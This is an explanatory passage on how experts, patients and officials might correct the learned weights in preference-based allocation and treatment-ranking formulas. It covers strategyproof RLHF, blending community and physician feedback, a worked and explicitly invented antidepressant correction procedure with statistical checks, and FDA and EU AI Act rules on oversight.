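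People can also exaggerate when a system learns their weights from comparisons. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study weighted sums fitted with the Bradley–Terry model and prove that one dishonest person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the worst case, that person pretends to care about an attribute that matters to nobody. However, with k people, any method that never rewards lying can produce as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit.

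The paper's own method fits each person's weights separately, takes the median for each attribute and allows for uncertainty in the fit by planning for the least favourable plausible weights. The possible gain from lying roughly halves when people answer four times as many questions. However, the proof assumes that a policy can adjust the average level of each attribute independently. Organ allocation can't do this, because sending lungs to sicker patients may mean transporting the lungs further.

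Lee and colleagues think manipulation is virtually impossible in their system because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. That seems right for a volunteer, but a food pantry in a poor neighbourhood would benefit from a higher weight on poverty in nearly every decision.

### A learned balance between patients and physicians

Instead of fixing each group's share of the votes, a system could learn it. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, propose doing this for communities and physicians. A language model turns two descriptions of the same case, one from each point of view, into lists of numbers. A small network converts each list into a score, and the software blends the scores:

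combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The logistic function then turns the result into a probability, such as the chance that a patient will keep taking a drug. If the community score is 2 and the physician score is −1, the probability is 62 percent when α is 0.5 and 40 percent when α is 0.2. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the software would predict that the patient continues in the first case and stops in the second.

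For the first 100 rounds of training, the software adjusts only the network. After that, it also tries different values of α and moves towards those that give a higher reward. The reward measures how often the predictions agree with each group's feedback, again weighting the groups by α. A mild penalty discourages values of α near 0 or 1.

Templin and colleagues simulated all the feedback. They generated 10,000 cases with a known outcome. The community commented on every case but gave the wrong answer at random with a set probability. The physicians commented on only some cases and were biased towards saying that patients would keep taking the drug. α moved towards the physicians as the community's answers became noisier, and towards the community as the physicians became more biased. It stayed near 0.5 when both sources were poor.

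The software moves α in a sensible direction but too far. Predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, yet the software tended to move it close to 0 or 1 when only one source was poor. The reward may explain this. Suppose the predictions agree with the community 95 percent of the time and with physicians 80 percent. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the reward from 0.875 to 0.935 even if no prediction changes, because the group that is easier to agree with counts for more. A designer who wants accuracy should choose α by its error on cases with known outcomes, as was done for the expert's share k in the earlier blending formula.

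More fundamentally, the simulation treats disagreement as error. It assumes that each case has a right answer, which each group reports imperfectly. Templin and colleagues motivate the method with a different kind of conflict, taken from a survey about cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about the risk of liver damage, then about how and how often they would take the drug. Their providers ranked how and how often the drug is taken as the two least important of six attributes. Neither group is noisy or biased here, so no outcome could show what α should be. A single α would also give physicians the same influence over the nuisance of injections as over the evidence on liver damage. Templin and colleagues also warn that relying heavily on community feedback could reinforce misinformation or let organised groups submit false answers.

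### Who should have the last word

Clinicians have a good claim to decide corrections that depend on facts. They can recognise a mistaken input, know what a side effect is like in practice and see what happens to patients afterwards. Most participants in the kidney interviews who thought AI could help still wanted a human to make the final decision, and they generally trusted medical experts to do so. But clinicians can know what a drug does without knowing how much a patient minds it. In the cholesterol survey, letting providers decide the ranking would have put two of the patients' top three concerns at the bottom of the list.

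When a resource is scarce, a correction that helps one patient harms another, and a patient's own doctor is not well placed to judge between them. This is a reason to let officials decide, since they can apply one rule to everybody and have to answer for it publicly. The kidney paper cites research in which nephrologists preferred to leave the social side of allocation to policymakers. But officials may respond to pressures that have little to do with the people the model ranks, and legal liability may have been one such pressure in the dispute over lung weights. Public accountability is also weak when few voters know that the formula exists, let alone what a change from 10 to 15 percent would do.

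People affected by the decisions know things about their own priorities that nobody else does, and they have to live with the consequences if the weights are wrong. For a choice like Emma's, which mainly affects her, that seems decisive once she understands the probabilities. It is much less decisive for allocating kidneys or donated food, because the people affected want different things and each gains from a formula that favours cases like their own. Those who take part may also differ from those with most at stake. The food project's participants were nearly all white and included none of the people who would eat the food, so the researchers relied on staff at recipient organisations to represent those people.

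The kidney paper suggests *citizens' assemblies*, in which a selected group of people discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Members could hear from clinicians about the consequences of a policy and from patients about living with them, and discussion could reveal reasons that don't show up in comparisons. This method suits decisions about shared resources better than a vote among competing patients does. An official would still have to decide whether to adopt the assembly's weights, including any that clinicians expected to lead to deaths.

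## Designing and testing a correction procedure

An official who adopts a new weight, whether from an assembly or one expert, needs a way to check it before it affects everyone the model ranks. Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for this. The ten steps below draw on evidence where there is any, and the table gives the main support for each.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. State the weight as a rate of exchange | Formal argument: a weight means nothing without its rating scale |
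| 2. Ask for the expert's value before showing the learned one | Formal argument, plus mixed evidence on anchoring |
| 3. Preview which past decisions would change, and for whom | Evidence from one case, the lung score |
| 4. Record the reason | Good sense |
| 5. Limit the size of the change | Indirect evidence from individual forecasts |
| 6. Test it on held-out choices | Formal argument |
| 7. Run it silently beside the old version | Good sense |
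| 8. Release it in stages | Formal argument: the later sites serve as a comparison |
| 9. Monitor subgroups | Evidence from one case, the lung score |
| 10. Set a date for expiry | Formal argument: the expert's best share shrinks as choices accumulate |

### One correction from proposal to expiry

Suppose 12 clinics rank antidepressants with the formula used for Emma. They inferred the weights from questions that patients answered in the waiting room, and the weight on sexual dysfunction was 0.10. A psychiatrist thinks patients care about it more than that. All the numbers that follow are invented.

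The clinics ask her how many percentage points of remission a typical patient would give up to lower the risk of sexual dysfunction by 10 points. She says three, which implies a weight of 0.30. Stated exchange rates can conflict with choices, as they did for the road safety programmes, so the clinics also ask which of two drugs a typical patient would prefer. The first has a 40 percent chance of remission and a 20 percent risk of sexual dysfunction, and the second has a 38 percent chance and a 10 percent risk. The drugs tie at a weight of 0.20. She picks the second, which implies a weight above 0.20 and so is consistent with her earlier answer.

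She sees the learned weight only after that. Its standard deviation is 0.06, and the clinics' statistician assumes that her mean squared error is three times the learned weight's variance. The blending formula then gives her value a share of one quarter, so the proposed weight is 0.15. The factor of three is a guess unless the clinics have a record of her earlier estimates. The formula also assumes that the learned weight is unbiased, which she disputes, so 0.15 is probably a cautious first step.

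For the preview, the software reruns 1,000 past patients with the new weight.

| Patients | Number | Top drug changes at 0.15 | Top drug changes at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 310 (31%) |
| Women | 600 | 66 (11%) | 180 (30%) |
| Men | 400 | 54 (13.5%) | 130 (32.5%) |
| Over 65 | 150 | 33 (22%) | 60 (40%) |

The preview also lists individual cases, because totals aren't enough. Emma would move from sertraline to venlafaxine, which would lower her chance of remission by 2 points and her risk of sexual dysfunction by 15 points. The list shows that 30 of the patients who would move to venlafaxine have high blood pressure. Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, and the formula has no attribute for this effect. The clinics keep the old recommendation for these 30 patients until the modellers add one, which leaves 90 changes.

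Experience with the lung score suggests that previews based on real cases can be accurate. OPTN re-sorted actual candidate lists and predicted a median distance close to the one that followed, whereas its original simulation got even the direction of the change wrong for type O candidates.

The psychiatrist then writes down her reason: patients answered in the waiting room, often next to relatives, and understated how much they mind sexual side effects. She also predicts that private answers will imply a higher weight. Choice data can test this claim because it is about facts. They could not test a claim that patients ought to mind more, because that would be a statement of her own values.

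The clinics allow any single revision to change at most 10 percent of past recommendations. The 90 changes fit within this cap, but a weight of 0.30 would exceed it. A cap on the change in weight would be less useful, because in Emma's case a tiny change can switch the top drug while a sixfold increase can leave it the same. Dietvorst and colleagues' evidence for limits concerns adjustments to single forecasts, so the case for capping a change to a formula is weaker.

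The waiting-room choices cannot test the correction fairly because they contain the fault the psychiatrist alleges. The clinics therefore ask 200 new patients ten questions each in private. The old and new weights predict different answers to 150 of the 2,000 questions. The new weight is right on 90 of these and the old one on 60, so accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. That figure assumes that all the answers are independent, but answers from the same patient are not, so the statistician should resample whole patients instead of single answers.

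The clinics could now refit the weight to the private answers and test it on further ones. Her value of 0.30 would then hardly matter, and the psychiatrist's lasting contribution would be spotting the fault.

For the next month, the software calculates both rankings for every new patient but shows physicians only the old one. Based on the preview, 400 patients should produce about 36 changes. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 60, so a count that high would suggest that the live data differ from the stored records. A silent run can catch a fault like the false zeros in Allegheny County before it affects anyone, but it doesn't test how physicians will react to the new ranking.

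Three clinics then switch to the new weight, and three more follow every two months, in random order. The clinics monitor a few groups that they named in advance, including the over-65s, whose recommendations changed most. Suppose a quarter of patients normally stop their drug within eight weeks. Among 60 older patients with changed recommendations, we would expect 15 to stop. Eighteen could easily be chance, but 24 would rarely happen by chance. Monitoring a small group can therefore reveal only large harms. Monitoring more groups doesn't solve this, and it produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5 percent false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The list should still include some groups that the correction doesn't mention, because they can be affected too, as when the blood-type correction also changed access by height.

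The new weight of 0.15 expires a year after the last clinics adopt it, unless the clinics renew it, and the old version remains available. By then the clinics may have four times as many choices, which would reduce the psychiatrist's best share from 25 to 8 percent, so renewing the weight without recalculating it would be a mistake.

### Estimating outcomes from stored records

The held-out test measured fidelity. *Off-policy evaluation* can assess a new rule against the outcome standard before any patient receives its recommendations. It uses records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how the new rule would have performed.

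Suppose the clinics' archive contains 200 patients for whom the new weight changes the recommendation from sertraline to venlafaxine. Physicians did not always follow the old recommendation, so some of these patients took venlafaxine.

| Depression | Took sertraline | Still taking it at 8 weeks | Took venlafaxine | Still taking it at 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
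| Severe | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All | 130 | 85 (65%) | 70 | 46 (66%) |

Overall the drugs look equal, but venlafaxine did better in both groups. Physicians gave it mostly to severely ill patients, who are more likely to stop either drug. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this by counting a patient more heavily if her treatment was unusual for someone like her:

estimated share still on the drug = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

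The sum covers the patients who took the drug that the rule recommends. n is the number of patients in the archive group, yᵢ is 1 if patient i was still taking the drug and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that a patient like patient i received it. Mildly ill patients had a 20 percent chance of getting venlafaxine, so each one who got it counts five times. Severely ill patients had a 50 percent chance, so each one who got it counts twice. The estimate for venlafaxine is (16 × 5 + 30 × 2)/200, or 70 percent. The same calculation gives 62.5 percent for sertraline.

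The estimated benefit is 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so these records are compatible with no benefit at all.

The method also depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully check from the records. No unrecorded factor can have influenced both the physicians' choices and the outcome. If physicians gave venlafaxine to patients whose relatives had done well on it, for example, the drug would look better than it is. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of receiving each drug. If physicians never prescribed venlafaxine to people with high blood pressure, the records can't show how those people would fare on it. Even small chances cause problems, because a patient who had a 2 percent chance of receiving her treatment would count 50 times, so a few unusual cases can dominate the result. Finally, one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome,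 which is a reasonable assumption for antidepressants but false for donated lungs.

Later evaluations would be more reliable if the software randomised the order of drugs with nearly equal scores and stored the probabilities, because researchers would then know how likely each recommendation was instead of having to estimate it. Even so, off-policy evaluation can show only that fewer patients would stop their drugs, not that patients consider the loss of 2 points of remission worthwhile.

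### Comparing clinics during a staged release

A staged release gives better evidence than comparing one year with the next, because the clinics still waiting show the effect of other changes over the same period. Suppose the share of patients who stop their drug falls from 25 to 21 percent in the first three clinics after they switch, and from 25 to 23 percent in the others over the same months. The estimated effect is a fall of 2 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first three clinics alone would give 4.

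This calculation assumes that both sets of clinics would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The random order makes that true on average, but three clinics can easily differ from nine by chance. A physician who works at two clinics may also carry new habits from one to the other.

The estimate is also implausibly large. Only 9 percent of patients get a different recommendation, so a fall of 2 points across all patients would require a fall of 22 points among those 9 percent. Most of the apparent effect is probably noise. Researchers should compare only the patients for whom the two versions disagree, which is possible because the software can calculate both rankings at every clinic.

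### A trial with a random correction

Neither method shows whether the psychiatrist's knowledge made the difference. This is worth checking because Dawes's random weights often outperformed models of the judges. A trial could randomise patients to three versions of the formula: the learned weights, the psychiatrist's correction, and a random correction of equal size.

"Equal size" should mean equal effects on decisions, since equal changes in two weights can have very different effects. For each patient, the computer would randomly draw a set of weights from those that keep the correct signs and change the top drug for 9 percent of past patients. Physicians would remove unsuitable drugs beforehand. Neither the physicians nor the patients would know which version produced the ranking, because people can prefer an edited model even when it predicts no better.

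If the psychiatrist's version did better than the learned one and the random version did not, the improvement would be due to her specific changes. If both did better, the learned weights were probably so poor that many different changes would have helped. If all three did about equally well, the weights may matter little for this outcome, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

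The trial could easily be too small. Suppose the psychiatrist's correction reduces the share of affected patients who stop their drug from 25 to 20 percent, and every physician follows the recommendation. An 80 percent chance of detecting this difference requires about 1,090 affected patients in each group. If 9 percent of patients are affected, that means about 12,100 patients in each group and 36,000 altogether, or more than seven years of new patients at these clinics. Comparing all patients instead of only the affected ones would shrink the average effect to 0.45 percentage points and require about 145,000 people in each group.

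The computer must calculate all three rankings before assigning a patient to a version. Researchers can then identify affected patients the same way in every group, and the comparison remains randomised.

A trial of fidelity would be much cheaper. Researchers could recruit patients for whom the learned and corrected versions favour different drugs, show them both drugs without saying which version favours which, and ask them to choose. If patients chose one version's drug 60 percent of the time, a trial of about 200 patients would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference. The trial would show which version better matches what patients choose, but not whether they fare better.

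Both trials would test one correction by one psychiatrist. To learn whether psychiatrists in general improve such models, researchers would need corrections from many psychiatrists and would have to count each psychiatrist, not each patient, as one observation.

### What the rules say about changing a weight

In the United States, the rules depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains when software that advises health professionals is not a device. One condition is that the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the 29 January text by the consultancy Innolitics, includes an example that resembles the clinics' tool. The software proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes account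 of the patient's preferences, and a professional revises and finalises it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software. But software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, so letting Emma see the ranking might change the tool's legal position.

That guidance defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA considers the problem worse when a decision is urgent, so it still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA has still not clarified which decisions are time-critical. The guidance has no specific rule for changed weights,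 but it recommends a plain-language account of how developers arrived at the recommendations and mentions expert panels as one possible basis. An expert's correction would presumably belong in that account.

A manufacturer of software that is a device can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both manual and automatic changes. It includes a question about which parts of the model will change, and gives "only a certain set of coefficients" as a possible answer. A weight is a coefficient, so a plan could include a correction like the psychiatrist's. However, the guidance's examples mostly concern retraining or new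 kinds of input, and none involves an expert setting a weight.

The manufacturer should set the pass mark in advance and not release a change that fails it. It should also compare each new version with the original and the latest one. Comparing with the original matters because four revisions that each alter 9 percent of recommendations could together alter up to 36 percent. The FDA guidance also covers subgroups, rerunning past patients' data and returning to an earlier version. The 2024 text doesn't mention automation bias. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in 2025, on 18 August according to the National Law Review, and that version is current. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may break the law.

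The European Union's AI Act protects overrides more clearly than corrections. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. The article has no provision for changing weights. If it applied to the clinics' software, a physician could reject sertraline for every patient like Emma and still have no right under Article 14 to correct the weight behind the recommendation. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, has a broader idea of oversight that includes adjusting a system's risk settings. He also warns against treating oversight as a panacea.

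Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. A correction could worsen the bias if physicians check recommendations less carefully once they hear that an expert has reviewed the formula.

The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

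### Trade-offs

Reviewing a correction delays it. If the private questions take two months and the silent run takes one, about 108 patients will get the old recommendation when the new weight would have given them a different one. The delay leaves them worse off if the psychiatrist is right and protects them if she is wrong. A reversed sign or a broken data feed is easy to verify, so the clinics could fix it within days and complete the other steps afterwards. A disputed rate of exchange should go through the full procedure first.

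Tailoring weights to individuals can conflict with treating them equally. Emma could answer the exchange-rate question herself and have her own weight without harming anyone else, but candidates for a donated lung need a common weight. Tailoring by clinic is harder to defend, because two patients with the same wishes could get different recommendations depending on where they live. The FDA's 2024 guidance allows local changes but asks manufacturers to state which local conditions justify them. A staged release creates the same inequality for six months but provides better evidence.

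A simple display is easy to understand but hides interactions. For example, "3 points of remission for 10 points of risk" doesn't show that the change would move 30 people with high blood pressure to venlafaxine. Showing every interaction is impractical because ten attributes form 45 pairs. Previewing real cases is a reasonable compromise, but a sample of 1,000 patients has a 37 percent chance of missing a combination of conditions that affects one patient in 1,000. The clinics should therefore add some invented patients with rare but dangerous combinations to the preview.
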